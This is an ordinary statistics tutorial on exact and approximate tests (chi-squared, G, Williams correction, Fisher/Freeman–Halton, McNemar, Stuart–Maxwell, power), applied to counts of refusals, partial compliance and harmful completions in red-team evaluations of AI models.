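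Correcting the mean of G can't solve this problem when the mean is already about right. For 100 equally likely categories with an expected count of 0.5 in each, the formulas of Koehler and Larntz give G a mean of about 101 and a variance of about 56. The chi-squared distribution has a mean of 99 and a variance of 198. G stays so close to its mean that it almost never reaches the cut-off, so the test rejected in only 0.24% of samples.

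For uneven null hypotheses, they recommended replacing the chi-squared distribution with a normal one whose mean and variance are calculated by treating the counts as independent Poisson variables. A few extremely small expected counts reduced the accuracy of this approximation for G only slightly. They advised having at least 15 observations, so it doesn't help with ten runs.

Resin's simulations cover a middle range, with a million samples of 100 observations in five categories, each tested against a randomly drawn null hypothesis. The chi-squared p-values for X² were accurate in most cases but tended to be too low when the exact p-value was below 0.1. Those for G were slightly too low on average. These results agree with the earlier studies, since the rarest category had an average probability of 4%, and so an average expected count of 4.

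Resin also lists five randomly chosen cases in which the exact p-value of G was between 0.01 and 0.1. Here they are in order of their smallest expected count:

| Smallest expected count | X²: exact | X²: chi-squared | G: exact | G: chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| 0.7 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 2.2 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| 3.8 | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.036 | 0.031 |
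| 6.4 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.067 |

The chi-squared p-value for G is too high in the two cases with an expected count below 1 and too low in the other three. For X², the only large error is in the top row, where the chi-squared p-value is less than half the exact one. Five cases are weak evidence by themselves, but the results agree with those of the larger studies.

### Small expected counts and uneven probabilities

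Most of the early studies used equally likely categories, so they did not show whether unequal probabilities themselves make the approximation less accurate. García-Pérez and Núñez-Antón (2001) tested this in *Small-sample comparisons for power-divergence goodness-of-fit statistics*. They examined six statistics and five corrections, with two to six categories, samples of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and nominal levels from 10% down to 0.1%. The accuracy of the chi-squared approximation depended only on the smallest expected count, whether that came from a small sample with equal probabilities or a large sample with unequal ones.

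This makes sense because a rare category's count has almost the same distribution whenever its expected value is the same. Suppose harmful completions have a 5% probability in 10 runs, or a 0.5% probability in 100 runs. The expected count is 0.5 either way. With 10 runs, 60% of evaluations have no harmful completions, 32% have exactly one, and 9% have two or more. With 100 runs, the figures are 61%, 30%, and 9%. The category's term in X² or G therefore has almost the same distribution in both cases, and the extra 90 runs don't make it smoother. The common categories have larger counts in the bigger evaluation, but the approximation was already better for their terms.

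The finding has limits, because no rule based only on the smallest expected count could predict how steeply the size of the X² test falls in the enumerations for 9, 10 and 11 runs. The smallest expected counts are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, but the size falls from 7.9% to 3.4%. García-Pérez and Núñez-Antón used at least 20 observations, where one more run usually changes the size less.

A smaller expected count doesn't always make the X² test less accurate. If the stricter standard allowed harmful completions in only 0.01% of runs, the expected count in 100 runs would be 0.01, and the size of the test would drop from about 11% to about 2.7%. This is because the category would be empty in 99% of evaluations, and X² would behave almost as if the category did not exist. Koehler and Larntz saw the same effect in large tables with one extremely rare category.

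García-Pérez and Núñez-Antón found that the chi-squared approximation was most accurate for X² when there were more than three categories and the smallest expected count was above a certain limit. That limit ranged from 0.1 to 1.5, depending on the number of categories, the sample size and the nominal level. Below it, G with a normal correction gave accurate tests. Their recommendation of X² doesn't extend to a typical red-team evaluation, which has three categories.

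*Comparisons of the X2, Y2, Freeman-Tukey and Williams's Improved G2 Test Statistics* (Lawal, 1984) covers three and four categories. According to Sharp, it found that X² performed as well as Williams-corrected G, which leaves little reason to use the correction. *Comparisons of Some Chi-Squared Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistics* (Lawal, 1993) compared several statistics under seven null hypotheses and found that none was clearly better at detecting departures. Lawal concluded that the choice should depend on how closely each test's false-alarm rate matches its nominal level. But with 1,000 samples per case, an estimated rate near 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the study could hardly distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 6%.

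### Counting grid points

The jumps from one sample size to the next can be explained geometrically. With three categories, the numbers of refusals and harmful completions fix the number of partial compliances, so each outcome is a point on a square grid. The outcomes that pass the X² test are the points inside an ellipse centred on the expected counts. The chi-squared approximation spreads the probability smoothly over the plane, which in effect replaces the number of points inside the ellipse with the ellipse's area. The number and the area are rarely equal, and the resulting error is called the lattice error, after the mathematical term for such a grid.

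Yarnold (1972), in *Asymptotic Approximations for the Probability that a Sum of Lattice Random Vectors*, derived a correction for it. For three categories with reference probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that X² is below a cut-off c is approximately the chi-squared probability plus

(N − V) × exp(−c/2) / (2πn√(p₁p₂p₃))

Here N is the number of grid points inside the ellipse, V is the ellipse's area, n is the number of runs, and π is the constant 3.14159...

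For 12 runs and three equal categories, the ellipse has an area of 43.5 but contains only 37 grid points. In the formula, each missing grid point lowers the probability of passing by 0.34 percentage points, for a total of 2.2, which gives a predicted size of 7.2%. The true size is 7.0%, so almost all of the test's excess false alarms come from the position of the grid.

The formula does worse for the example's standard. With ten runs, the ellipse has an area of 14.6 and contains 16 grid points, which gives a predicted size of 3.5%, while the true size is 4.9%. The expected count of harmful completions is only 0.5, so the ellipse extends past the edge of the possible results. Four of the 16 points are impossible outcomes with a negative number of runs in some category, such as (9, 2, −1). Yarnold found the formula very accurate for the distributions in his numerical study, but it is also a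 large-sample approximation, and the expected count here is too small for it.

Siotani and Fujikoshi (1984), in *Asymptotic approximations for the distributions of multinomial goodness-of-fit statistics*, extended the method to G. They split the probability into a smooth part, which would be the whole probability if counts could take any value, and a part that accounts for the jumps between whole numbers. The smooth part for G depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the reference probabilities, the same quantity that determines Williams's divisor. To a first approximation, dividing G by Williams's divisor removes the error in the smooth part but doesn't change the error from the jumps.

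The lattice error is also the larger of the two in big samples with few categories. The error that Williams's divisor removes shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With three categories, however, the largest total error in the chi-squared probabilities can shrink no faster than about n^(−3/4), according to results reviewed by Gaunt (2022) in *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of the power divergence family of statistics*. Ten times as many runs would divide an error of order 1/n by ten, but an error of order n^(−3/4) by only 5.6. With six or more categories, the total error for X² shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

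Gaunt's own results measure the error differently, by comparing averages of smooth functions of the statistic. On that measure, both X² and G approach the chi-squared distribution at the rate 1/n for any number of categories. But a test's decision to reject or not is not a smooth function of the statistic, so every jump in the statistic's distribution affects the test's accuracy.

Gaunt also gives an error bound for the probabilities themselves, which goes to zero only if the smallest expected count keeps growing. This supports the emphasis on that count, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For three categories, it stays above 1, the largest error a probability can have, until the smallest expected count is at least 47 million.

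### The dispute over Bartlett-type corrections

The lattice error is the basis of a theoretical objection to Williams's correction and similar ones. For continuous data, Barndorff-Nielsen and Hall showed in *On the Level-Error After Bartlett Adjustment of the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (1988) that Bartlett's adjustment leaves an error of order only 1/n² in the false-alarm rate. For counts, Frydenberg and Jensen argued from numerical studies in *Is the 'improved likelihood ratio statistic' really improved in the discrete case?* (1989) that the adjustment does not, in general, make the error shrink any faster as n grows. They found its effect in small samples unclear and "in no way comparable" with the improvement for continuous data.

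Yarnold's work explains why one should expect this. Rescaling G moves the cut-off, but it cannot change the order in which outcomes become extreme or create outcomes between the existing ones. Whether moving the cut-off helps depends on which outcomes it crosses, and in the enumeration with 12 runs it crosses none. Yarnold concluded that smooth approximations of this kind "should never be used" for lattice data, at least in the form he tested for X².

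Donald Pierce and Dawn Peters took a more favourable view in 1992. According to Sharp, they studied tests of a single parameter and found that simple adjustments to the signed square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic gave excellent approximations. The sign shows the direction of the departure from the null hypothesis. In a red-team evaluation, this result would apply to a question such as whether the harmful-completion rate is above 5%, with the other two categories merged, but not to a test of all three categories at once.

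Later theory supports a middle position, that such refined methods can help with counts but their discreteness limits how much. Davison, Fraser and Reid (2006), in *Improved likelihood inference for discrete data*, adapted the methods to counts and contingency tables. Their version is accurate to second order, one step better than the usual approximations, while the corresponding methods for continuous data reach third order.

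Sharp replied to Frydenberg and Jensen with simulations of two-way tables, which classify each observation in two ways. Every table had five columns and two to five rows. In each row, one cell had an expected count of 1, and the other four all had the same expected count, either 2, 3, 4 or 5. For each of the 16 designs, Sharp drew 10,000 samples in which the null hypothesis was true. The rejection rates below are for tests at a nominal 5% level, averaged over the four table sizes. The corrected versions estimate the row and column probabilities from the data.

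| Expected count in the other cells | X² | G | G, first-order correction | G, second-order correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 9.9% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |

The uncorrected G test rejected between 7.5% and 12.6% of the time in the individual designs. Williams's first-order correction brought every rate to between 4.5% and 5.8%. Because of this large improvement, Sharp calls Frydenberg and Jensen's view too pessimistic for two-way tables.

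The near-perfect 5.0% in the top row is partly luck, because the correction did not give G the right distribution. In the same four designs, the corrected test rejected too often at a nominal 10% (11.0% to 12.0% of the time) and too rarely at a nominal 1% (0.5% to 0.6%), and happened to be about right at 5%.

Sharp's results don't contradict Frydenberg and Jensen's evidence against the correction, because the two sets of results come from different kinds of tables. Frydenberg and Jensen's evidence, as Sharp reports it, comes from one-way tables with three and four categories. Sharp's smallest table has ten cells, four degrees of freedom and 18 expected observations, and none of his designs has an expected count below 1. Sharp also points out that with more cells, the statistic can take many more values, so the gaps between them narrow and the data behave more like continuous data.

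A test of ten runs against a standard with three categories resembles Frydenberg and Jensen's tables, and the enumerations support their findings. For this standard, Williams's correction moves the size of the test further from 5% with 9, 10 and 11 runs. With 12 runs in three equal categories, it doesn't change the size. Sharp's evidence is more relevant to large two-way tables, such as five outcome categories for each of several models.

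Hosmane tried to avoid the problem of jumps in G's distribution by deriving an adjustment from a smoothed version of G. In simulations, the modified statistic outperformed uncorrected G. But the work covers only equally likely categories, so it doesn't show how well the adjustment performs when the expected proportions are 80%, 15% and 5%.

### The rule of five

Textbooks usually give a simpler criterion, that the chi-squared distribution should be used only if every expected count is at least 5. A more lenient version requires every expected count to be above 1 and allows up to a fifth of them to be below 5. Koehler and Larntz trace this kind of advice to a 1954 paper by William Cochran. With three categories, even the lenient version allows no expected count below 5, because a fifth of three is less than one. Both versions therefore require at least 100 runs under the example's standard,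 and at least 5,000 if the standard allows harmful completions in 0.1% of runs.

The rule does not guarantee that G is accurate. Fifteen runs in three equally likely categories give expected counts of exactly 5, but a complete enumeration shows that G rejects a true null hypothesis 7.2% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Williams's correction reduces this to 6.2%. G becomes less accurate with more categories, as the rate of 12.6% with 100 categories showed. Sharp found no textbook rule designed for G and advises against using G uncorrected in small samples.

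For X², the rule is often stricter than necessary. The test's size in the same 15-run case is 4.3%. In Sharp's X² tests, the size also stayed below 5% in all 16 designs, even where most expected counts were only 2, though the tests were conservative. For equally likely categories, Koehler and Larntz judged the chi-squared approximation adequate for X² when there are at least three categories and at least ten observations, and the squared sample size is at least ten times the number of categories. They add that expected counts can then be as low as 0.25.

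An expected count of 0.25 is easy to misapply, because it meets their conditions only with at least 40 observations in 160 categories. With three categories, the minimum of ten observations gives expected counts of at least 3.3. Even then, the approximation may not be accurate enough for a red team, since 12 runs in three equally likely categories meet every condition and the test still has a size of 7.0%.

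John Roscoe and Jackson Byars proposed in 1971 using the average expected count instead of the smallest. For strongly skewed null hypotheses, they recommended an average of at least 2 for a test at the 5% level and at least 4 at the 1% level. Nine runs in three categories have an average of 3, so the example's standard would satisfy the 5% rule, but the X² test then has a size of 7.9%. The average can be high enough even when the expected count in the rare category is too small for the approximation to be accurate. Koehler and Larntz concluded that no minimum average can work for every uneven null hypothesis.

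Another rule takes account of how many expected counts are small. Lawal and Upton (1980), in *An Approximation to the Distribution of the X2 Goodness-of-Fit Statistic*, proposed a log-normal approximation to X² in place of the chi-squared one. They consider it valid if the smallest expected count is greater than

r / d^(3/2)

where r is the number of expected counts below 5 and d is the degrees of freedom. The ten-run example has two expected counts below 5 and two degrees of freedom, so the limit is 0.71 and the expected 0.5 harmful completions fall short of it. Fifteen runs would be enough, with an expected count of 0.75. Lawal strongly recommended this approximation in the 1993 comparison, though as a co-author of the method he was not a neutral judge.

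All these rules date from a time when listing the outcomes took a lot of computation. Three categories and 15 runs give only 136 possible outcomes, so an evaluator can calculate the actual size of the planned test instead of relying on a minimum count. The calculation has to use the exact number of runs, since one run more or fewer can change the size by several percentage points.

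## Comparing two models or two versions

Before releasing a new version of a model, a developer usually wants to know whether it behaves worse than the last one. Suppose a red team runs model A 12 times and model B 12 times, using a different prompt for every run.

| | Refusal | Partial compliance | Harmful completion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
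| Both | 15 | 5 | 4 | 24 |

Model B refused half as often as model A and completed the harmful task three times as often, but the appropriate exact test gives a p-value of 0.170.

### Why an earlier model's rates are not a standard

Treating model A's proportions as the reference distribution greatly overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test takes model A's rates as known. The expected counts for model B are 10, 1 and 1, and the exact multinomial test, ordered by probability, gives a p-value of 0.0015. But model A produced only one harmful completion in 12 runs, so a 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends from 0.2% to 38%.

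Giving both models more runs doesn't solve the problem. With equal numbers of runs, the difference between the two sets of counts has twice the variance the test assumes, so X² is on average twice as large as it should be. In large samples, the test would then find a significant difference at the 5% level between two identical models in about 22% of comparisons. If the earlier model had ten times as many runs as the new one, the figure would be 6.6%, which may be tolerable.

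A small sample can also miss a category. A model with a true harmful-completion rate of 5% has a 54% chance of producing no harmful completions in 12 runs. The reference distribution would then give them a probability of zero, and a single one would make the new model fail the test. If two identical models have this rate and each is run 12 times, this happens in 25% of comparisons.

Testing whether two models share the same category probabilities can lead to a different conclusion than testing one model against a written standard, even when the percentages are the same. In the ten-run evaluation, the exact p-value against the written standard was 0.030. If the standard's percentages had come from 20 runs of an earlier model, with counts of 16, 3 and 1, the exact test described next would give a p-value of 0.207.

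### Fisher's exact test with three categories

If both models have category probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability of every table with the same row and column totals as the observed one contains the factor p₁^15 × p₂^5 × p₃^4. The unknown probabilities therefore cancel when an evaluator compares the observed table only with those tables. Ronald Fisher used this idea for two categories, and Freeman and Halton's *Note on an Exact Treatment of Contingency, Goodness of Fit* (1951) extended it to larger tables.

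The calculation is like dealing cards. The evaluator writes the 24 outcomes on cards, shuffles them and deals 12 to model A and 12 to model B. If the models have the same category probabilities, every deal is equally likely. There are 2,704,156 ways to choose model A's 12 cards. To give it 10 refusals, one case of partial compliance and one harmful completion, the dealer must choose 10 of the 15 refusals (3,003 ways), one of the five cases of partial compliance and one of the four harmful completions. The probability of the observed table is

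3,003 × 5 × 4 / 2,704,156 = 0.022

The totals allow 30 tables. The next table gives the probabilities of the 15 in which model A has at most two cases of partial compliance. The other 15 are the same tables with the models swapped, and have the same probabilities.

| Partial compliance by A | 0 harmful by A | 1 harmful | 2 harmful | 3 harmful | 4 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0067 | 0.0074 | 0.0024 |
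| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0222 | 0.0555 | 0.0476 | 0.0119 |
| 2 | 0.0111 | 0.0740 | 0.1428 | 0.0952 | 0.0185 |

The p-value is the total probability of all tables no more probable than the observed one. Twenty of the 30 tables meet this condition, and their probabilities sum to 0.170. Ordering the tables by X² or by G selects the same 20, so the dispute over orderings doesn't affect the p-value here. The mid-p value is 0.148.

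With these totals, a test at the 5% level rejects if and only if one model has either all five cases of partial compliance, or four of them and all four harmful completions. If model B had produced all four harmful completions but only three of the five cases of partial compliance, the p-value would have been 0.065.

The same method works for unequal numbers of runs and for more than two models, although the number of possible tables grows quickly. Agresti (2001), in *Exact inference for categorical data*, notes that a four-by-four table with 20 observations can have over 40,000 alternatives with the same row and column totals. With 100 observations, there can be about 7 billion. Specialised algorithms can handle some of these cases. For the others, the evaluator can simulate the p-value by repeatedly shuffling the outcomes among the models.

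### How close the approximations come

X² and G can also compare two models, with expected counts calculated from the pooled runs. Each model had half the runs, so its expected counts are half the column totals, or 7.5, 2.5 and 2. Summing over all six cells gives an X² of 4.467 and a G of 4.673. There are two degrees of freedom because, once the totals are fixed, only two of the six counts can vary freely.

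Williams also derived a divisor for two-way tables. As Sharp gives it, the formula is

q = 1 + (Σ1/r − 1)(Σ1/c − 1) / (6N(R − 1)(C − 1))

where N is the total number of runs, R and C are the numbers of rows and columns, and r and c are the probabilities of the individual rows and columns. Nobody knows the column probabilities, so the evaluator substitutes the observed proportions. The row reciprocals sum to 4 and the column reciprocals to 12.4, which gives a divisor of 1 + (3 × 11.4)/288, or 1.119.

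| Method | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| G, chi-squared | 4.673 | 0.097 |
| X², chi-squared | 4.467 | 0.107 |
| G, Williams-corrected | 4.177 | 0.124 |
| Exact test, mid-p value | | 0.148 |
| Exact test | | 0.170 |

Here the correction moves the p-value of G towards the exact one, whereas in the ten-run example it moved the p-value away. The smallest expected count is 2 here and was 0.5 there. The correction still covers only about a third of the distance. Given the totals in this example, the true mean of G is 2.37, and dividing by 1.119 lowers it to 2.12, still above the chi-squared mean of 2. Even a divisor computed from the true mean would give a p-value of only 0.139. The remaining gap arises because the exact p-value changes in steps, jumping from 0.125 to 0.170 when the sum includes the observed table and its mirror image, which swaps the two models.

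Using the observed proportions would make a reciprocal infinite if a column total were zero, so Sharp instead estimates each reciprocal as (N + 1)/(T + 1), where T is the row or column total. This gives a divisor of 1.096 and a p-value of 0.119. Assuming equal probabilities across rows and across columns gives a divisor of 1.083 and a p-value of 0.116.

The differences matter more when the evaluator must decide whether to reject. If two identical models produced these totals, the G-test at a nominal 5% level would reject in 12.5% of deals and the corrected test in 8.8%. X² and the exact test would each reject in 4.2%. Sharp's more favourable results for the correction come from larger tables. With only 30 tables to list, an evaluator has little reason to use any of the approximations.

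### The dispute over fixing the totals

The red team did not set the total of 15 refusals in 24 runs in advance, and it would probably change if they repeated the evaluation, so some statisticians consider it artificial to compare only tables with that total. Conditional tests fix the totals, while unconditional tests let the outcome totals vary.

The argument over conditional and unconditional tests began with two categories. Suppose the red team records only whether each model refused, and model A refused in 10 of 12 runs and model B in 5 of 12. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.089. George Barnard proposed an unconditional alternative in 1945. For each refusal rate that the two models might share, the evaluator calculates the probability, over all possible totals, of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the largest of these probabilities. With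 outcomes ordered by X², the probability is 0.038 at a shared refusal rate of 50% and peaks at about 68%, which gives a p-value of 0.045, about half of Fisher's.

The result again depends on how the outcomes are ordered. *Hypothesis Testing in Contingency Tables* (Keer, 2023) describes two well-known choices. Barnard's own test builds its ordering one step at a time, each time adding the outcome that keeps the maximum probability lowest. Boschloo's test, from 1970, orders the outcomes by their p-values under Fisher's test. It rejects whenever Fisher's test does and sometimes when Fisher's test doesn't, so it is never less powerful. For the example, Boschloo's test gives a p-value of 0.042.

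Both kinds of test keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% whatever refusal rate the models share. Fisher's test also does this for each possible total number of refusals, while the unconditional test does so only on average across those totals. The table shows how often each test, at a nominal 5% level, would reject if two identical models made 12 runs each. The unconditional test in the table uses X².

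| Refusals in 24 runs | Fisher's test | Unconditional test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 13 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 14 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 17 | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Highest rate over all totals | 2.3% | 4.5% |

The unconditional test detects more real differences because its overall false-alarm rate is close to the permitted 5%. It gets that close by exceeding 5% for some refusal totals, including the 15 in the example, where the rate is 8.9%. A developer whose model fails could object to that higher rate. The red team could answer that it promised at most 5% over all comparisons, and that the test meets this limit.

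Fisher thought that uninformative outcomes should not affect the strength of the evidence. Keer illustrates this with an experiment on six fish tanks, three of them treated with ozone. Fish died in every untreated tank and in none of the treated ones. There are 20 ways to choose three tanks from six, so Fisher's one-sided p-value is 1/20. Barnard's is 1/64, because the total number of tanks with dead fish could also have been different. Barnard's p-value is smaller partly because fish could have died in all six tanks or in none, although neither result could have shown anything about ozone.

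Fixing the totals usually loses little, as defenders of Fisher's test also argue, because the totals usually carry almost no information about the difference between the groups. There are exceptions. Keer repeats a published analysis of a seasickness drug, in which 31 of 34 treated patients and 18 of 30 untreated ones stayed well. The totals alone carried hardly any information about the drug's effect, but they carried a good deal when Keer changed the second figure to 2 of 30. Frank Yates argued in 1984 that in such cases the individual counts show the difference so clearly that the extra information hardly matters.

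Barnard gave up his unconditional test in 1949 after corresponding with Fisher. In 1978, Joseph Berkson renewed the practical objection that Fisher's test is conservative. Barnard and Yates replied that the apparent loss of power comes from insisting on a fixed 5% level that whole-number counts can't reach. This is a good reason to report the p-value itself, but when a red team has to give a verdict under a rule fixed in advance, the unconditional test is better with two categories.

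Random assignment gives a stronger reason to fix the totals. Agresti points out that Fisher's test can be justified by considering all the ways the subjects could have been assigned to the two groups. A red team can use this argument if it divides 24 prompts between the models at random. Under the hypothesis that each prompt would have ended in the same category with either model, the total number of refusals is fixed and only the assignment varies. This hypothesis is stricter than equal category probabilities because it concerns each prompt separately. The argument doesn't require the 24 prompts to be a random sample of attacks.

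The dispute matters much less in practice with three categories. The fixed totals allow only five different p-values in the two-category example but 15 in the full three-category table, so the exact test can come closer to its nominal level. Mehta and Hilton (1993), in *Exact Power of Conditional and Unconditional Tests*, calculated power for tables with two rows and three columns and found that the advantage of the unconditional test "rapidly vanishes".

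Unconditional tests also become harder to run. With 12 runs per model and three categories, there are 8,281 possible pairs of results, and the evaluator has to maximise over two unknown probabilities instead of one. An R package by Calhoun offers Barnard's and Boschloo's tests, but only for two categories. Keer knew of no software for larger tables and wrote some, then compared 14 tests, 12 of them unconditional. No test was the most powerful in every situation. Some of the new tests, which use an optimisation program to choose the rejection region, often had higher power than the older unconditional tests. But their rejection regions at stricter significance levels don't always lie inside those at looser levels, so a result could be significant at the 4% level and not at 5%. For three categories, the Freeman–Halton test is the sensible default.

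A Bayesian comparison doesn't require choosing which totals to fix. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models answering separate questions, with each answer either right or wrong. In small samples, intervals from Fisher's test contained the true odds ratio more often than their stated coverage. As in their clustered simulations, intervals from the central limit theorem were too narrow, while Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage when the data were drawn from the prior they assume.

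If every refusal rate is equally plausible beforehand, there is a 98% probability in the example that model A's true refusal rate is higher than model B's. The same calculation gives an 84% probability that model B has the higher harmful-completion rate. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's test, 0.045, equals the Bayesian probability that model B refuses more often, calculated with an extreme prior that favours model B.

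### Using the order of the categories

The Freeman–Halton test would give the same p-value if the labels "partial compliance" and "harmful completion" were swapped in both models' results. A red team can use the order of severity by scoring each outcome, such as 0 for refusal, 1 for partial compliance and 2 for harmful completion. Model A's scores then add up to 3 and model B's to 10. If the 24 cards were dealt at random, each model's total would average 6.5.

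The exact permutation test counts the deals in which model A's total is at least as far from 6.5 as the observed 3, which means 3 or less, or 10 or more. Of the 2,704,156 possible deals, 305,760 meet this condition, so the two-sided p-value is 0.113. If the red team had decided beforehand to test only whether model B is worse, it could report half of this, 0.057.

Scores focus the test on a general shift towards more or less severe outcomes, which makes it more likely to detect such a shift. Agresti and Yang (1987), in *An empirical investigation of some effects of sparseness in contingency tables*, simulated tables with two rows and three ordered columns in which the association was weak. With 50 observations, an ordinary X² test at the 5% level detected the association in 13% of samples, while tests that used the order detected it in 16% to 20%. With ten rows and ten columns, the figures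 were 5% and about 28%. The gain for three categories is modest, and all these tests would miss a weak association in most small evaluations.

However, a score test can miss other kinds of difference. Suppose one model refuses 4 times and partly complies 8 times, while another refuses 8 times and completes the harmful task 4 times. Both have a total score of 8, so the score test gives a p-value of 1, whereas the Freeman–Halton test gives 0.0008. Scores are suitable only if the red team is willing to count two cases of partial compliance as equivalent to one harmful completion.

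Many tables can have the same total score, which makes the p-value larger. Kim and Agresti (1995), in *Improved Exact Inference About Conditional Association in Three-Way Contingency Tables*, reduce this effect by including a tied table only if it is no more probable than the observed one. Unlike the mid-p value, this method guarantees the nominal level. It doesn't change the p-value here because the observed table is the most probable of those with its score. If the counts were 9, 3 and 0 for model A and 6, 2 and 4 for model B, the total score would be the same, but the method would lower the p-value from 0.113 to 0.069.

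Merging categories is a simpler way to focus the test. If the red team combines partial compliance and harmful completion into one category of non-refusals, Fisher's test gives the two-sided p-value of 0.089 found above. This is the same as scoring the three categories 0, 1 and 1. It assumes that the difference between partial compliance and harmful completion doesn't matter, which is reasonable if the developer requires the model to refuse. Merging refusal with partial compliance instead compares one harmful completion with three.

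| Scores for refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 0, 2, 3 | 0.076 |
| 0, 1, 1 (non-refusals merged) | 0.089 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.113 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 0.137 |
| 0, 0, 1 (refusal and partial compliance merged) | 0.590 |

As with the orderings, the red team has to choose its test before it sees the counts, because a p-value is valid only if the team would have used the same test whatever the results were. Suppose the team runs the Freeman–Halton test, the test with scores of 0, 1 and 2, and both merged versions, and then reports the smallest p-value. If two identical models had produced the totals in the example, that p-value would be significant at the 10% level in 17% of deals. Choosing the direction afterwards is just as misleading. The merged comparison has a one-sided p-value of 0.045, but if the team would have tested the other direction had model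 A done worse, it must report 0.089.

### Both models on the same prompts

If both models receive the same 12 prompts, the outcomes are paired by prompt, so the evaluator needs to swap the labels "A" and "B" within each prompt rather than shuffle all 24 outcomes together. If the models behave alike, each pair of outcomes was equally likely to occur in reverse, however difficult the prompt. Swapping equal outcomes changes nothing, so only the prompts on which the models differ affect the test result.

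With two categories, this gives the exact McNemar test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. Under the null hypothesis, each prompt on which exactly one model refused is like a coin toss that decides which model it was. If there are d such prompts, and the model that did better refused on k of them, the two-sided p-value is

2 × (probability of k or more heads in d tosses of a fair coin)

with a maximum of 1. In the earlier example with ten prompts, model A refused eight and model B five. If model A was safer on all three prompts where they differed, the p-value is 2 × 1/8, or 0.25. If they differed on seven prompts and model A was safer on five of them, it is 0.45. At least six prompts must differ, all in the same direction, before the p-value can fall below 0.05.

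With three categories, the evaluator needs a table of how the two models' outcomes pair up. The table below has the same totals as before (10, 1 and 1 for model A, and 5, 4 and 3 for model B).

| | B refuses | B partly complies | B completes the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A partly complies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A completes the harmful task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models differ on six prompts, and model B's outcome is worse on each. The model labels can be assigned on these prompts in 2^6, or 64, ways. With outcomes scored 0, 1 or 2, model B's total is 7 points higher than model A's. Only the observed assignment and its reverse give a difference this large, so the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031.

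The Stuart–Maxwell test also allows for the pairing but needs no category scores. It compares the two models' totals in all three categories. Its statistic here is 5.56, with a chi-squared p-value of 0.062. To get an exact p-value, the evaluator can swap the model labels within pairs and recalculate the statistic for all 64 assignments. Six of them give a value at least as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

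| Use of the categories | Different prompts | Same prompts, paired as above |
|---|---|---|
| All three, without order | 0.170 | 0.094 |
| Scores of 0, 1 and 2 | 0.113 | 0.031 |
| Non-refusals merged | 0.089 | 0.063 |

Pairing helps here because the models tend to fail on the same prompts, so it removes much of the variation between prompts. If they fail on different prompts, pairing can weaken the result. Suppose model B had refused the one prompt on which model A completed the harmful task, and had done worse than model A on seven others: partial compliance instead of refusal on four, harmful completion instead of refusal on two, and harmful completion instead of partial compliance on one. The totals would be the same, but the paired score test would give a p-value of 0.148. Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing makes the comparison more precise when the models' results are positively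 correlated, but can increase the variance when they are negatively correlated. They expect the correlation to be positive usually, because difficult questions tend to be difficult for both models.

An evaluator with paired data should use a paired test even if an unpaired test gives a smaller p-value. Label swapping also works with several runs per prompt. The evaluator keeps each model's runs of a prompt together and swaps them as a block, so that correlation between repeated runs does not inflate the false-alarm rate.

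## Planning the number of runs and reporting the result

Before its first run, a red team can calculate how often the planned test would detect a model that falls short of the standard. If the test would detect such a model only one time in four, the team can still add runs or make a more modest claim. After the runs, the team has to report how much uncertainty the counts leave, because a p-value alone does not show this.

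### Calculating power

Power depends on the alternative, a specific set of category probabilities that the red team wants to detect. With ten runs and outcomes ordered by probability, only the 12 outcomes with at least six refusals and at most two harmful completions pass. To find the power, the evaluator uses the multinomial formula to calculate the probability of each of these outcomes under the alternative, adds the 12 probabilities and subtracts the total from 1.

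If the model's true rates are 50% refusal, 30% partial compliance and 20% harmful completion, the 12 outcomes have a total probability of 0.33, so the power is 0.67. A smaller change is much harder to detect. If harmful completions triple to 15% while partial compliance stays at 15% and refusals fall to 70%, the same 12 outcomes have a total probability of 0.75, so the power is only 0.25.

The ordering also affects power. Exact tests based on X² or G fail (8, 0, 2) instead of (5, 4, 1), which lowers the power against the first alternative to 0.61 and raises it against the second to 0.29. A red team mainly worried about harmful completions might prefer these tests for that reason, despite their odd treatment of partial compliance.

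The same calculation for larger evaluations, with outcomes ordered by probability, gives these figures:

| Runs | Actual size | Power against 50%, 30%, 20% | Power against 70%, 15%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0% | 67% | 25% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 90% | 43% |
| 50 | 4.8% | over 99% | 70% |

With 20 runs, the model fails if it refuses 12 times or fewer, completes the harmful task four times or more, or produces (17, 0, 3). That last outcome is an anomaly, because (16, 1, 3) is worse but passes. The red team can let (17, 0, 3) pass too if it decides this in advance, which lowers the test's size to 4.4%.

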